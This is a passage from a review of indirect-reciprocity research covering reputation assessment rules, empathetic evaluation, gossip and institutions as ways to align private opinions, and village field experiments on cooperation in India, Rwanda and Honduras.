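| **L2, consistent standing** | bad | bad | 56.8% | 63.0% | 10.1% |
| **L8, judging** | bad | bad | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **L5** | bad | good | 65.4% | 70.1% | 42.3% |
| **L6, stern judging** | bad | good | 50.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

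These two verdicts account for most of the pattern. Followers consider nearly 90% of their fellow followers good if a good donor may help a bad recipient without losing their reputation. The figure is 65% or less if that help makes the donor bad, because anyone who helps someone whose reputation is disputed then offends those who consider that person bad. Defectors do better if a bad donor can become good by refusing a bad recipient, since they can then earn good reputations by refusing each other. Only standing and staying avoid both problems, and the result for staying depends on players' initial opinions of each other.

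The first verdict, approving of good people who help bad ones, also matters in two other models. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* concludes that it is crucial under private assessment, because cooperators otherwise lose their good standing. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, which replaces good and bad with a continuous scale, finds that it is key to how quickly a population recovers from a single disagreement.

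When Hilbe and colleagues let strategies compete, only standing, consistent standing and staying persisted, and even then cooperation typically stayed below 70%. Unconditional helpers are one reason. Under every rule except judging, followers thought better of them than of each other, because people who never refuse help can't earn a bad opinion by refusing the wrong person. Suppose the percentages for standing also held in a population made up almost entirely of its followers. With $b=5$ and $c=1$, an unconditional helper would get help 8.3 percentage points more often than a follower, gaining about 0.42 per round, and would lose only about 0.12 by helping people whom followers refuse. Unconditional helpers would therefore spread, and defectors can exploit them. However, when players often tried new strategies at random, standing and staying could coexist with unconditional helpers and sustain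 some cooperation.

Forgiveness does not protect these rules from errors as it did tit for tat. In the simulations of *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, players who sometimes gave a good verdict where their rule required a bad one created new disagreements, because others did not forgive the same act at the same time. Players who sometimes helped people they considered bad also helped defectors. Neither kind of generosity allowed the five failing rules to evolve. Only staying benefited, and only when players helped people they considered bad a small fraction of the time.

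In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) studied public reputations. They evaluated all 1,048,576 combinations of 16 strategies with 65,536 assessment rules, which can take account of both players' reputations and actions. They tested each combination in three games: the prisoner's dilemma; the snowdrift game, where it pays to cooperate with a defector; and the stag hunt, where it pays to do whatever the other player does.

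A group of 1,024 combinations was far more stable than other cooperative ones. In all of them, players in good standing help the good and refuse the bad, and players are judged good if and only if they act as the strategy prescribes. Of the leading eight, only consistent standing and stern judging belong to this group. Under standing, simple standing, L4 and staying, players can help a bad partner and still be judged good, so unconditional cooperators can invade these norms in stag hunts.

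These are the same four rules whose followers kept a good opinion of each other when opinions were private. Condemning those who help the bad protects a population from unconditional cooperators if everyone agrees on who is bad, but spreads disagreement if they don't. Peña and colleagues assumed public reputations throughout, so stability in their sense is not evidence that a rule would work among people who form their own opinions.

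### Judging donors by their own view of the recipient

Carl would have approved of Ann's help if he had judged it by her opinion of Bob. Radzvilavicius and colleagues included this kind of judgment, called empathetic evaluation, in a model of the donation game.

The population is very large and consists of unconditional helpers, defectors and discriminators. Each observer forms an opinion of a donor from one interaction. The observer judges the act by the recipient's reputation in the donor's eyes with probability $E$, and otherwise by the recipient's reputation in the observer's own eyes. At $E=0$ everyone is egocentric, as in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, and at $E=1$ everyone takes the donor's view.

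There are two kinds of error. A donor who means to help fails to do so with probability $e_1$, and an observer records the opposite of the correct verdict with probability $e_2$. Under stern judging, a donor who means to help someone whom the observer treats as good therefore gets a good reputation with probability

$$\varepsilon = (1-e_1)(1-e_2) + e_1e_2 .$$

Let $g$ be the probability that a random observer considers a random person good, and $g_2$ the probability that two random observers both do. A discriminator who meets a recipient faces an egocentric observer in one of four situations:

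| Donor's opinion of recipient | Observer's opinion of recipient | Probability | Chance that the observer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | Good | $g_2$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| **Good** | Bad | $g-g_2$ | $1-\varepsilon$ |
| **Bad** | Good | $g-g_2$ | $e_2$ |
| **Bad** | Bad | $1-2g+g_2$ | $1-e_2$ |

The middle two rows are the cases in which the observer condemns a donor who acted correctly by their own lights. With an observer who takes the donor's view these cases disappear, leaving the first with probability $g$ and the last with probability $1-g$. The share of observers who consider a discriminator good is therefore

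$$g_{\text{disc}} = E\big[g\varepsilon + (1-g)(1-e_2)\big] + (1-E)\big[g_2\varepsilon + (g-g_2)(1-\varepsilon+e_2) + (1-2g+g_2)(1-e_2)\big].$$

A defector refuses everyone, and observers approve only if they treat the recipient as bad or make a mistake. Both kinds of observer treat a random recipient as good with probability $g$, so for any $E$

$$g_{\text{def}} = g\,e_2 + (1-g)(1-e_2).$$

Radzvilavicius and colleagues assume that opinions settle before strategies change, and that the three strategies then spread according to the replicator equation. Under each of the four rules (stern judging, simple standing, scoring and shunning), a population ends up either with only defectors or cooperative with no defectors, depending on its starting mix of strategies. Greater empathy widens the range of starting mixes that lead to cooperation under every rule except scoring, where it makes no difference.

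### The lead over defectors

Discriminators can keep defectors out only if they have better reputations. Subtracting the two equations gives their lead under stern judging:

$$g_{\text{disc}} - g_{\text{def}} = (\varepsilon-e_2)\,\big[E\,g + (1-E)(2g_2-g)\big].$$

With full empathy, the lead is proportional to $g$, so it is positive as long as anyone has a good reputation. Without empathy, it is proportional to $2g_2-g = g-2(g-g_2)$, where $g-g_2$ is the probability that a donor considers the recipient good while the observer considers them bad. This disagreement is therefore subtracted twice. If opinions are no better than coin tosses, $g=1/2$ and $g_2=1/4$, so this lead is zero.

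A population made up only of egocentric discriminators reaches exactly that point. Two observers' opinions of the same person are independent in such a population, so $g_2=g^2$. Substituting this into the reputation equation with $E=0$ and solving for the equilibrium gives $g=1/2$ whenever observation errors occur, however rare they are. Stern judging also gave 50% in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. Discriminators still help half the people they meet, but they would help a defector just as often.

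How much empathy is enough? Let discriminators make up a fraction $f$ of the population while the rest defect. Each discriminator gets more help than a defector from other discriminators, but pays to help the people it considers good. It earns more if

$$b\,f\,(g_{\text{disc}}-g_{\text{def}}) > c\,g .$$

At $E=1$, $g$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$f > \frac{c}{b\,(\varepsilon-e_2)} .$$

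Radzvilavicius and colleagues' main example has $b=5$, $c=1$ and both error rates at 2%, so $\varepsilon=0.9608$ and the right-hand side is $1/(5\times0.9408)$, or 21%. Their formula for the tipping point gives the same figure. Once discriminators take over, the share seen as good settles at $(1-e_2)/(2-\varepsilon-e_2)$, which is 96%, while a lone defector would look good to 6% of observers.

With less empathy, it takes more discriminators to resist defectors, and they think less well of each other:

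| Empathy $E$ | Discriminators needed to outdo defectors | Share seen as good when all are discriminators |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 21% | 96% |
| **0.5** | 36% | 83% |
| **0.11** | 100% | 56% |
| **0** | no share is enough | 50% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes well before empathy is complete. In this example, the population is already stable and fairly cooperative when observers take the donor's view only half the time.

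### Why the best rule changes

The same calculation works for the other three rules. Each entry in the table gives the discriminator's lead over a defector, divided by $\varepsilon-e_2$:

| Rule | Full empathy | No empathy |
|---|---|---|
| **Scoring** | $g$ | $g$ |
| **Simple standing** | $g$ | $g_2$ |
| **Shunning** | $g$ | $g_2$ |
| **Stern judging** | $g$ | $2g_2-g$ |

Scoring ignores the recipient, so disagreement about the recipient can't affect how observers judge the donor. Under simple standing, disagreement matters only when the donor refuses, because observers approve of any help. Stern judging relies most on opinions about recipients, so disagreement matters whether the donor helps or refuses, and it does the most harm under this rule.

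Radzvilavicius and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 players who copied more successful players and occasionally tried a strategy at random. With high empathy, stern judging produced the most cooperation, followed by simple standing and scoring. As empathy approached zero, scoring produced the most. Shunning always produced the least. Across the range of $E$, average cooperation went from almost none to almost complete. When players tried random strategies more often, the differences narrowed, because stern judging and simple standing did worse at high empathy and better at low empathy.

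Scoring does best at low empathy because, apart from a few mistakes, the people with good reputations have helped somebody. Under egocentric stern judging, defectors would be as likely as anyone else to have a good reputation. Scoring does give fewer people good reputations: in a population of discriminators with the error rates above, only 34% have one, compared with 50% under egocentric stern judging.

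Simple standing fails for a different reason. Even without empathy, its discriminators do clearly better than defectors, but unconditional helpers have even better reputations because they never refuse to help someone an observer regards as good. These helpers spread until discriminators make up only about 22% of the population, according to the paper's formula for the stable mixture. A lone defector in that mixture would earn only about 0.2% less than everyone else, so defectors can easily spread by chance in a finite population. Greater empathy protects discriminators from undeserved blame, so their share rises to 45% at $E=0.5$, and unconditional helpers disappear once $E$ reaches about 0.78.

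Someone who often disagrees with others about who deserves help, and seldom knows what they think, loses less by using scoring. This might help to explain why many players in Milinski and colleagues' 2001 experiment seemed to use it. But those players saw the same records, so at most they may have brought into the laboratory a habit that serves them well outside it.

### Can empathy itself evolve?

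Empathy benefits the population, but that doesn't explain why an individual would judge empathetically. Radzvilavicius and colleagues let $E$ vary between individuals, who copied it from those with higher payoffs. They started with discriminators only and asked whether someone with slightly more or less empathy than the rest would do better.

Observers get no direct reward for judging others fairly, but empathy affects their payoffs through the opinions it leads to. Once most people have good reputations, an empathetic observer under stern judging thinks well of more people than an egocentric one, and therefore helps more often, losing $c$ each time. In return, those who judge this observer by their own opinions will usually approve of the help, because they too consider most people good.

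This return disappears at both extremes. If hardly anyone is empathetic, opinions are close to coin tosses and helping somebody is no more likely to win approval than refusing. If almost everyone is empathetic, they judge a donor by the donor's own opinions, so thinking badly of people and refusing them costs no reputation. Selection therefore favours more empathy only in between. Under stern judging the two turning points are

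$$E^* = \frac12 \pm \sqrt{\frac14 - \frac{(1-c/b)\,(c/b+1-\varepsilon-e_2)}{(\varepsilon-e_2)^2}} .$$

Without errors these are $c/b$ and $1-c/b$. With $b=5$, $c=1$ and 2% errors they are 0.27 and 0.73. A population that starts above 0.27 evolves to 0.73, where about 93% of people look good. One that starts below 0.27 evolves towards complete egocentrism. Defectors then take over, and selection no longer acts on empathy. Larger benefits widen the range of favourable starting points and raise the final level of empathy.

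Shunning has only one turning point, at about 0.19 in the same example, and above it empathy rises to 1. Observers condemn every refusal under this rule, so people with a low opinion of others always damage their own reputations. But complete empathy does not bring much cooperation here, since only 34% of people look good in the resulting population, the same share as under scoring.

Under simple standing, empathy first moves to an intermediate level from any starting point, but unconditional helpers can then invade. As they spread, the favoured level of empathy falls, which lets in more of them, until empathy reaches zero. The population is then left in the fragile mixture described above and eventually ends up defecting.

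These results explain how empathy can persist better than they explain how it begins. Under stern judging, selection favours more empathy only once the average $E$ exceeds a quarter, so people would need some other reason to take each other's viewpoint until then. Parental care is one possible reason, since Radzvilavicius and colleagues mention research suggesting that emotional empathy evolved there. But feeling for a child is a different ability from working out what a stranger thinks of a third person.

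### What the model takes for granted

An empathetic observer in this model knows what the donor thinks of the recipient. This is a strong assumption, because the most obvious clue to the donor's opinion is whether the donor helps, and that clue is unreliable. If Ann refuses to help Bob, she probably thinks badly of him, but a defector who thinks well of Bob would refuse too. Under stern judging, an observer who took every refusal as a sign of a low opinion would approve of every refusal, and defectors would have good reputations.

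Defectors also have a reason to lie. Suppose a defector who refuses someone it considers good can pass this off as an honest low opinion with probability $\phi$. Under stern judging with full empathy and no errors, the discriminator's lead shrinks from $g$ to $g(1-\phi)$, so a population of discriminators resists defectors only if

$$\phi < 1-\frac{c}{b} .$$

This is the same limit as for defectors who pose as cooperators when people choose partners. With $b=5$ and $c=1$ it is 80%, or 77% with the 2% errors. The population becomes fragile well below this limit. If half of all false excuses succeed, discriminators must make up 43% of the population to outdo defectors, compared with 21% if none do. Empathy in this model therefore depends on people being able to tell honest opinions from excuses.

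Everyone in the model also applies the same assessment rule. Real observers may disagree about whether it is right to help a bad person, even when they know Ann's opinion of Bob. Radzvilavicius and colleagues leave competition between assessment rules to future work, along with the possibility that people adjust their empathy to the kind of population they live in.

Direct tests on people seem to be lacking. An experimenter could give a donor and an observer different information about the same recipient, and vary whether the observer knows what the donor was told. If people judge empathetically, they should excuse a refusal more often when they know the donor had seen a bad record. Paying donors to misreport what they saw would show how well observers recognise false excuses. The experiments on emotional empathy described earlier can't answer these questions, because a participant who feels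 sorry for a defector may forgive without considering what the defector believed.

The assumption that each observer judges a donor on a different interaction makes opinions as independent as possible, which puts egocentric observers at a disadvantage. It matters less than it might seem, because players in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations mostly witnessed the same interactions, and stern judging still left them with random opinions of each other. People who watch the same events can still come to disagree about each other if they never compare their conclusions.

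If everyone held the same opinions, $g_2$ would equal $g$, and the lead without empathy, $2g_2-g$, would become $g$, the same as with full empathy. Radzvilavicius and colleagues note that earlier models with public reputations are mathematically equivalent to their own at $E=1$. Gossip or a trusted institution could therefore have the same effect as empathy by making opinions agree, without anyone needing to know what the donor thought.

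## Gossip, institutions and other ways to bring opinions into line

Since 2020, theorists have proposed several ways other than empathy to reduce disagreement about reputations. People could gossip, follow a public institution, watch more of each other's behaviour, or rate each other on a finer scale than good or bad.

### How much gossip it takes

*A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) adds gossip to a model much like that of Radzvilavicius and colleagues. People judge each donor privately, then gossip for $T$ rounds. In each round, each person asks a random group member about Bob, adopts that member's opinion, and repeats this for everyone else in the group. People then make new observations and gossip again, until reputations settle.

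This copying adds no information about how anyone behaved, but it makes opinions more alike. In a group of $N$, two people who ask about Bob ask the same member with probability $1/N$, and then they agree. Otherwise they are as likely to disagree as before. Each round therefore removes a fraction $1/N$ of the remaining disagreements, and the fraction left after $T$ rounds is about $e^{-T/N}$.

Gossip can also come from one source. If each person consults the same source with probability $Q$, the donor and the observer have both done so with probability $Q^2$, and then they agree. Kawakatsu and colleagues show that the two kinds of gossip are equivalent when $Q^2=1-e^{-T/N}$, and that $Q^2$ plays exactly the same role as the empathy parameter $E$. They also derive how much gossip discriminators need to keep out defectors under stern judging. As errors become rare, their condition simplifies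 to

$$1-e^{-T/N} > \frac{c}{2b}.$$

The left-hand side is the share of disagreements that gossip removes. With $b=5$ and $c=1$ it must exceed 10%, or 11% if both error rates are 2%. The table applies the model to a group of 100 discriminators with those error rates:

| Rounds of gossip | Chance of consulting a common source, for the same effect | Equivalent empathy $E$ | Share seen as good |
|---|---|---|---|
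| **0** | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| **12 (just enough)** | 33% | 0.11 | 56% |
| **40** | 57% | 0.33 | 70% |
| **100** | 80% | 0.63 | 90% |

In a group of 100, twelve rounds of gossip require each person to hear 12 opinions about each of the other 99 people before anyone makes new observations. A group of 1,000 needs about 118 rounds, or more than 100,000 opinions per person. Gossip between random peers can therefore plausibly align opinions only in small groups. A common source works equally well at any group size. Real gossip probably falls between the two, since some people are much better connected than others.

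Experiments support a link between gossip and cooperation. In *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016), people played four rounds of a public goods game. Some could send notes about group members to those members' future partners, and some could pay to reduce other members' earnings. The option to gossip raised both cooperation and earnings. The option to punish lowered earnings and had no overall effect on cooperation. The result doesn't show that gossip worked by creating agreement, because people who know that others may write about them have a reason to behave well even if the readers never compare opinions.

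### Following an institution

*Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021), by Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, describes an institution whose announcements replace private opinions. Each member judges a donor on a different interaction, and the institution announces a verdict that everyone uses. A tolerant institution calls the donor good if at least one member approves, while a strict one requires every member to approve.

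The best choice depends on the assessment rule. The model's equations give these results for $b=5$, $c=1$ and 2% errors:

| Institution | Scoring: discriminators seen as good | Scoring: discriminators needed to outdo defectors | Stern judging: discriminators seen as good | Stern judging: discriminators needed to outdo defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two members, tolerant** | 99.8% | 11% | 99.8% | 30% |
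| **One member** | 34% | 21% | 96% | 21% |
| **Two members, strict** | under 0.1% | no share is enough | 93% | 14% |

Under scoring, discriminators lose their good reputation when they refuse to help bad people. If one member of the institution saw Ann refuse somebody, the other probably saw her help, so a tolerant institution still rates her as good, and bad reputations no longer spread from person to person. A strict institution makes the problem worse. Under stern judging, discriminators seldom do anything that a member would condemn, so the institution can be strict without doing them much harm. Strictness then makes it harder for defectors to get a good reputation while defectors are still common.

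In simulations with 50 players, a suitable institution produced high cooperation under all four rules, including scoring and shunning. The institution usually needed only two members.

The paper examines whether people would follow an institution if they could rely on their own judgment instead. It starts with one follower among discriminators who judge privately, and lets players copy those who earn more. Under stern judging, following a strict institution can spread. Private opinions are close to random at first, so few people have the approval of every member of the institution. The first follower therefore earns more by refusing to help almost everyone, while others still think badly of the follower only about half the time. Helping becomes common only as more people join. Once everyone follows the institution, people who go back to their own judgment do worse, because they refuse to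 help some recipients whom everyone else considers good.

Followers of an institution generally spread less easily among empathetic people, who already agree enough to cooperate and have less to gain from following one. The paper compares this to the finding in economics that outside incentives can weaken people's own motivation. It doesn't explain how an institution arises.

### Watching more than one act

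People can also be tolerant without an institution. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (2024), Michel-Mata and colleagues proposed that each person judge others from several observations and tolerate some bad behaviour. Berger's tolerant scoring from 2011, which forgives one refusal out of two, was an early version of this idea.

People can come to agree about each other's reputations by observing more than one interaction. Suppose everyone is a discriminator who watches two of Bob's interactions and considers him good unless both looked bad. With the same 2% error rates, people then think well of 99.8% of others under either scoring or stern judging. When they judge from a single act, the figure is 34% under scoring and 50% under stern judging. Only 4% of people consider a lone defector good. Nearly everyone judges correctly, so they agree without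 talking to each other.

This remedy is better at maintaining cooperation than at starting it. Under stern judging, discriminators must make up about 46% of the population to outdo defectors, compared with 21% under full empathy. Tolerance also encourages small abuses. If no one made errors, someone who helped good recipients only 90% of the time would still look good to 99% of observers, and would earn 4.05 per round while everyone else earned 4. This kind of cheating can't appear in models that include only unconditional helpers, defectors and discriminators.

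Graded scores make judgments more tolerant by drawing on a longer record. Suppose each observed act raises or lowers a person's score by one point, and people help anyone whose score is above a threshold. A single misperception then seldom changes whom they help. Kawakatsu and colleagues list this approach among the possible solutions to the problem of private opinions, citing Schmid and colleagues' *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023).

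### What each cure requires

| Cure | What people need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Empathetic evaluation** | Knowledge of what the donor thinks of the recipient | Donors can lie about their opinions |
| **Gossip among peers** | A great deal of communication | Stories change in the retelling, and people lie |
| **Institution or common source** | Trust in the source | Members can be biased or take bribes |
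| **Several observations** | Memory, and chances to watch everyone repeatedly | People can cheat occasionally without penalty |
| **Graded scores** | Memory of a running score for each person | Newcomers have no record, and old scores can hide recent changes |

Several observations and graded scores are the hardest to corrupt because they don't depend on anyone's honesty. But they are practical only where people often see each other act, which is also where gossip is easiest. In large populations, people rarely see a stranger act even once, so an institution may be the only realistic option.

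Why people gossip also needs explaining, because gossip is an assumption of the model. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* uses a simulation to argue that people cooperate with gossipers because gossipers spread reputations. Gossipers therefore do well and become more common, which maintains the reputation system.

### False gossip and corrupt institutions

More gossip is not always better, even if everyone is honest. Suppose listeners in a group of 100 misunderstand 1% of the opinions they hear. According to Kawakatsu and colleagues' formulas, after a very long period of gossip, two people would disagree about 40% of the others, compared with 50% if they formed their opinions by tossing coins. Half of all opinions would be favourable whatever people had done, because the errors would have erased what anyone originally saw.

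Biased errors can do less harm than unbiased ones. If people tend to turn bad reports into good ones, cooperation needs less gossip. When errors are frequent, even a strong bias towards bad reports helps, because opinions that all shift in the same direction still come to agree. Liars usually want to protect a friend or harm a rival, but the model doesn't cover lies about particular people because its bias affects everyone equally.

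Glynatsi and colleagues calculate how much protection defectors would need. Let $\phi$ be the probability that a defection goes on the public record as cooperation, for example because the defector has deceived the witnesses. Let $e$ be the probability that intended help fails, and $\mu$ the probability that the record gets a reputation wrong. Stern judging is stable only if

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{(1-\phi)(1-e)(1-2\mu)}.$$

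With $b=5$, $c=1$ and the other two error rates at 2%, cooperation survives as long as fewer than 79% of defections pass as help. The limit for false excuses under empathetic evaluation is almost the same, because both lies give defectors a good name they don't deserve.

Slander, by contrast, can make everyone wrongly believe that Ann is bad. Stern judging then requires them to refuse to help her, and they look good for doing so. Because they all agree, no disputes arise that might expose the mistake. Ann can recover her good reputation by helping a good person, unless the slander continues.

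Researchers still know little about what keeps gossip honest. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* lists dishonest gossip among the field's main unsolved problems. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* considers whether people could protect themselves by cross-checking what they hear. The 2022 paper *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* states the concern in its title.

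For institutions, the 2021 paper offers a rough calculation of how to prevent bribery. If $N$ people each pay a tax $t$ per round, shared among $M$ members, and a member who takes a bribe $B$ loses this income with probability $p$, the bribe isn't worth taking if

$$(1-p)B < \frac{Nt}{M}.$$

Suppose 100 people pay 0.1 each to support two members, who therefore earn 5 per round. If half of all bribes are discovered, a member should refuse any bribe below 10. A good reputation until the next verdict is worth at most 5 to a defector, so one defector wouldn't offer enough. Three defectors paying almost 5 each could together offer enough, unless taking several bribes made discovery more likely.

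A defector needs to bribe only one member of a tolerant institution but every member of a strict one. But in a strict institution, a single hostile member can ruin anyone's reputation. Scoring and shunning need tolerant institutions, so they are more exposed to bribery, while stern judging works best with strict ones and is more exposed to slander.

### Recent theory of shared reputations

Most of the newest theory assumes that everyone already shares the same opinions, so it describes what is possible after gossip or an institution has produced that agreement.

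Glynatsi and colleagues give exact conditions for stability at any error rate. These extend the earlier condition for worthwhile helping to cover rules that consider the donor's own reputation. As errors vanish, the leading eight need only $b>c$. Another 16 combinations of rule and strategy can sustain full cooperation if $b>2c$. Under these, people in bad standing regain good standing by refusing to help good recipients. This saves them the cost of helping, so good standing is worth only $b-c$ instead of $b$.

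Missing information does not always make cooperation harder to sustain. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares two kinds of missing information. In the first, people see only some of a donor's actions, and the donor's reputation stays the same when nobody is watching. The conditions for cooperation don't change, because if people see only a tenth of all actions, each reputation lasts ten times as long and is worth ten times as much. This result holds only if people stay in the group long enough for their reputations to matter.

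In the second kind, people sometimes don't know the recipient's reputation. If they know it with probability $q$, cooperation requires $qb>c$, as in Nowak and Sigmund's model. Donors must also treat unknown recipients as good, which Kim and Murase compare to the principle of "innocent until proven guilty". Punishment can then help. If people pay $\alpha$ to take $\beta$ from anyone known to be bad, the condition becomes

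$$q(b+\beta) > \max(c,\alpha).$$

With $b=5$, $c=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=4$, punishment reduces the share of reputations people need to know from 20% to 11%. It lowers payoffs very little as long as hardly anyone has a bad reputation. But if errors often give people bad reputations they don't deserve, punishment can leave everyone worse off than if nobody cooperated.

Both results depend on shared opinions. When people judge privately, seeing less of each other's behaviour makes them disagree more. According to Kim and Murase, *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* proves that once opinions are completely independent, no social norm can keep cooperation stable in a population where everyone follows it.

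In a group, a player may face good and bad people at the same time. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied a three-player public goods game in which each contribution costs 1 and the group shares a return of $R$. With 2% errors and $R=2$, they found 656 stable cooperative combinations of assessment rule and strategy. At $R=1.1$, where contributing barely benefits the group, only 128 remained. All 128 follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both others are good, and players who are themselves in good standing refuse if exactly one is bad.

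When bad reputations are rare, a bad player's partners are usually both good, so each of them sees one good and one bad player. They have to stop helping because of that one person, harsh as it may seem, or a bad reputation would have no consequences.

In their abstract, Wei and colleagues call the principle necessary and sufficient for cooperation, which is too strong. At $R=2$, 528 other combinations were stable and cooperative, although they produced less cooperation. The principle isn't always sufficient either, as they acknowledge in their discussion. For 12 of the 128 combinations, cooperation can collapse permanently if too few people have good reputations at the start, because bad players then have little chance to redeem themselves.

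The principle may also be fragile in groups larger than the groups of three and four that Wei and colleagues tested. If 4% of people have a bad reputation, a player finds that everyone else has a good reputation 92% of the time in a group of three, but only 46% of the time in a group of 20.

Peña and colleagues also find a role for contrition. In 256 of the 1,024 highly stable combinations described earlier, players in bad standing must cooperate with everyone until they regain their good name. If players always manage to cooperate when they intend to, then as assessment errors become rare, these are the only highly cooperative combinations that stay stable in every prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift game and stag hunt in the study. Of the leading eight, only consistent standing is among them.

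The snowdrift game shows why contrition matters. If two players in bad standing meet under a rule that requires both to defect, they regain good standing but earn very little in that round. A contrite player would cooperate instead and stay in bad standing for another round. In some snowdrift games, cooperating with a defector twice earns more than one round of mutual defection followed by one of mutual cooperation, so contrite players can take over. Where contrition is already the rule, players who refuse to make amends always do worse.

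Contrite players have to know that they are in bad standing, which is easy when reputations are public. When opinions are private, Ann may be good in Carl's eyes and bad in Dana's. If she makes amends by helping somebody bad, Dana will approve, but Carl will condemn her because he sees a good person helping a bad one.

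## Village experiments on ties, peers and lasting differences in cooperation

Researchers have run games in villages to test whether social ties sustain cooperation and whether cooperation spreads, because laboratory players are usually strangers who never meet again. Villagers who cheat a neighbour in a game may have to live for years with that neighbour and everyone the neighbour talks to.

### Promises to close and distant partners

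*Social Networks as Contract Enforcement* (Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy, 2016) reports an experiment with 645 people in 34 villages in Karnataka, India. Earlier surveys had recorded which villagers visited, advised, lent to and prayed with each other. The experimenters put participants in pairs who could see and talk to each other. In every round, one partner received 250 rupees, about two days' wages, and the other received nothing. Before learning who would get the money, both announced how much they would share. The experimenters paid each player for only one round, chosen at random, so anyone who disliked risk had a good reason to share.

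In one version, the experimenters enforced the announced transfer. In the other, the lucky player could give less than announced, or nothing. Everyone played both versions, each time with a new, randomly assigned partner.

An earlier version of the paper, *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement* (2014), reports that removing enforcement reduced transfers by about 10% on average and made what players had left after sharing vary about 20% more. The drop in transfers depended on social distance, which is 1 for two people with a direct tie, 2 for a friend of a friend, and so on. According to the 2016 version, each extra step reduced transfers by another 3.5% when nobody enforced them. The closest pairs shared practically as much without enforcement as with it, while pairs eight steps apart shared 27.5% less.

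Affection alone doesn't explain this, because people who liked their friends more would have given them more in both versions, but social distance made no significant difference when the experimenters enforced the transfers. Chandrasekhar and colleagues think close partners kept their word because they had more to lose after the experiment. Alternatively, people may feel worse about breaking a promise to a friend, which would also matter only without enforcement.

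Villagers with ties to each other tended to be similarly generous. Pairing villagers at random reduced this problem of homophily, but the experimenters could not assign friendships, so close pairs may still have differed from distant ones in other ways.

### A well-connected witness

People who cooperate only with those close to them miss many opportunities. *Network Centrality and Informal Institutions* (Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy, 2015) studied 40 villages in Karnataka, where only 16% of possible pairs were within two steps of each other in the social network. It tested whether a third villager could help the more distant pairs cooperate.

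A sender with 60 rupees decided how much to pass to a receiver. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the receiver decided how much to return. In some games a third villager watched. In others, the third villager could also fine the receiver, paying 1 rupee for every 4 that the receiver lost. The experimenters assigned all three roles at random, and everyone knew who was playing.

The third villager's effect depended on their centrality, which is high for people whose contacts are themselves well connected. When the third villager could impose fines, senders passed on more to receivers if that villager was at the 75th percentile of centrality rather than the 25th, and the difference was 21% of the average transfer. Breza and colleagues attribute about two fifths of this difference to the third villager's presence as a witness and three fifths to the power to fine. The estimate for witnesses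 is fragile because it became very noisy without controls for caste, wealth and similar characteristics.

Adding a third villager made no difference on average. Punishers who were central in the network helped socially distant pairs, but punishers on its edge made senders less generous than they were without a third villager. Local leaders and people of high caste were no more effective than others.

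The experimenters chose the third villager at random, but they couldn't make anybody central, and central people might also be more respected or better judges. A follow-up experiment on savings gives some direct evidence that central people spread news. Breza and Chandrasekhar randomly assigned some savers a monitor who received regular reports on their progress. Savings rose by 35% with an average monitor, and by another 14% for each standard deviation of the monitor's centrality. Sixty-three percent of the monitors said they had told others about the saver. More than a year later, other villagers were more likely to know whether a saver had beaten their goal if the monitor was central.

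### News from the next village

In Rwanda, talk between villages may have raised cooperation by accident. In 2013, researchers ran a public goods game in the Rusizi district with 12 people per village. Each player had 400 francs, more than a day's income for almost half the district's population, and each 100 francs contributed returned 25 to every player. In one village, all 12 players contributed everything. When the surprised survey team asked why, a woman said that a friend in a neighbouring village had played two days earlier and advised her to contribute the maximum, and that she had passed the advice on.

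Coutts (2019), in *Identifying communication spillovers in lab in the field experiments*, looked for the same effect across 147 villages. Some were within 1.75 km of a village where people had already played, so news could have reached them. Contributions in these villages were 11% to 14% higher than in similar villages with no such neighbour. The effect was larger than in 99% of 10,000 simulations that randomised the order of visits, and it was no longer significant beyond 2.5 km. It came entirely from conditional cooperators, which suggests that the news worked by raising people's expectations of each other.

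Nobody recorded the conversations, and the order of the visits wasn't random. Coutts matched villages on everything in the planner's data, such as size and distance from the road. But the planner was a local who had supervised an earlier census, and he may have known things about the villages that the data didn't contain. Coutts also settled on 1.75 km after starting with 2 km, though the results for 2 km were similar. The evidence is good, but weaker than a randomised experiment would provide.

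### High and low contributors in Honduras

The largest of these village experiments removed personal ties from the game. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, by Marios Papamichalis, Nicholas Christakis and Feng Fu, covers 2,591 people who played in 134 villages in western Honduras in 2022 and 2023. In each village, the experimenters randomly divided 15 to 20 people into groups of five, which stayed together for ten rounds. Players knew their groupmates came from their village, but not who they were. They saw only avatars, couldn't talk and didn't know how many rounds there would be.

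Each player had 12 lempiras per round. The experimenters doubled the pooled contributions and divided them equally, so each lempira contributed returned 0.4 to its giver, as in the standard laboratory game. The stakes were high, since players took home between two and six days' income.

Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, while the differences between players grew. The number who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, but the number who gave everything hardly changed. Papamichalis and colleagues conclude that players separated early into a high path and a low path and rarely changed afterwards. The table compares the first round with the last, counting 6 lempiras or more as high:

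| | Finished high | Finished low |
|---|---|---|
| **Started high** | 1,055 (69%) | 472 (31%) |
| **Started low** | 195 (18%) | 869 (82%) |

About three quarters of players ended the game as they began it, as either high or low contributors, and low contributors were less likely to switch than high ones. Each extra lempira in the average of a player's first three contributions was associated with 85% higher odds of a high final contribution.

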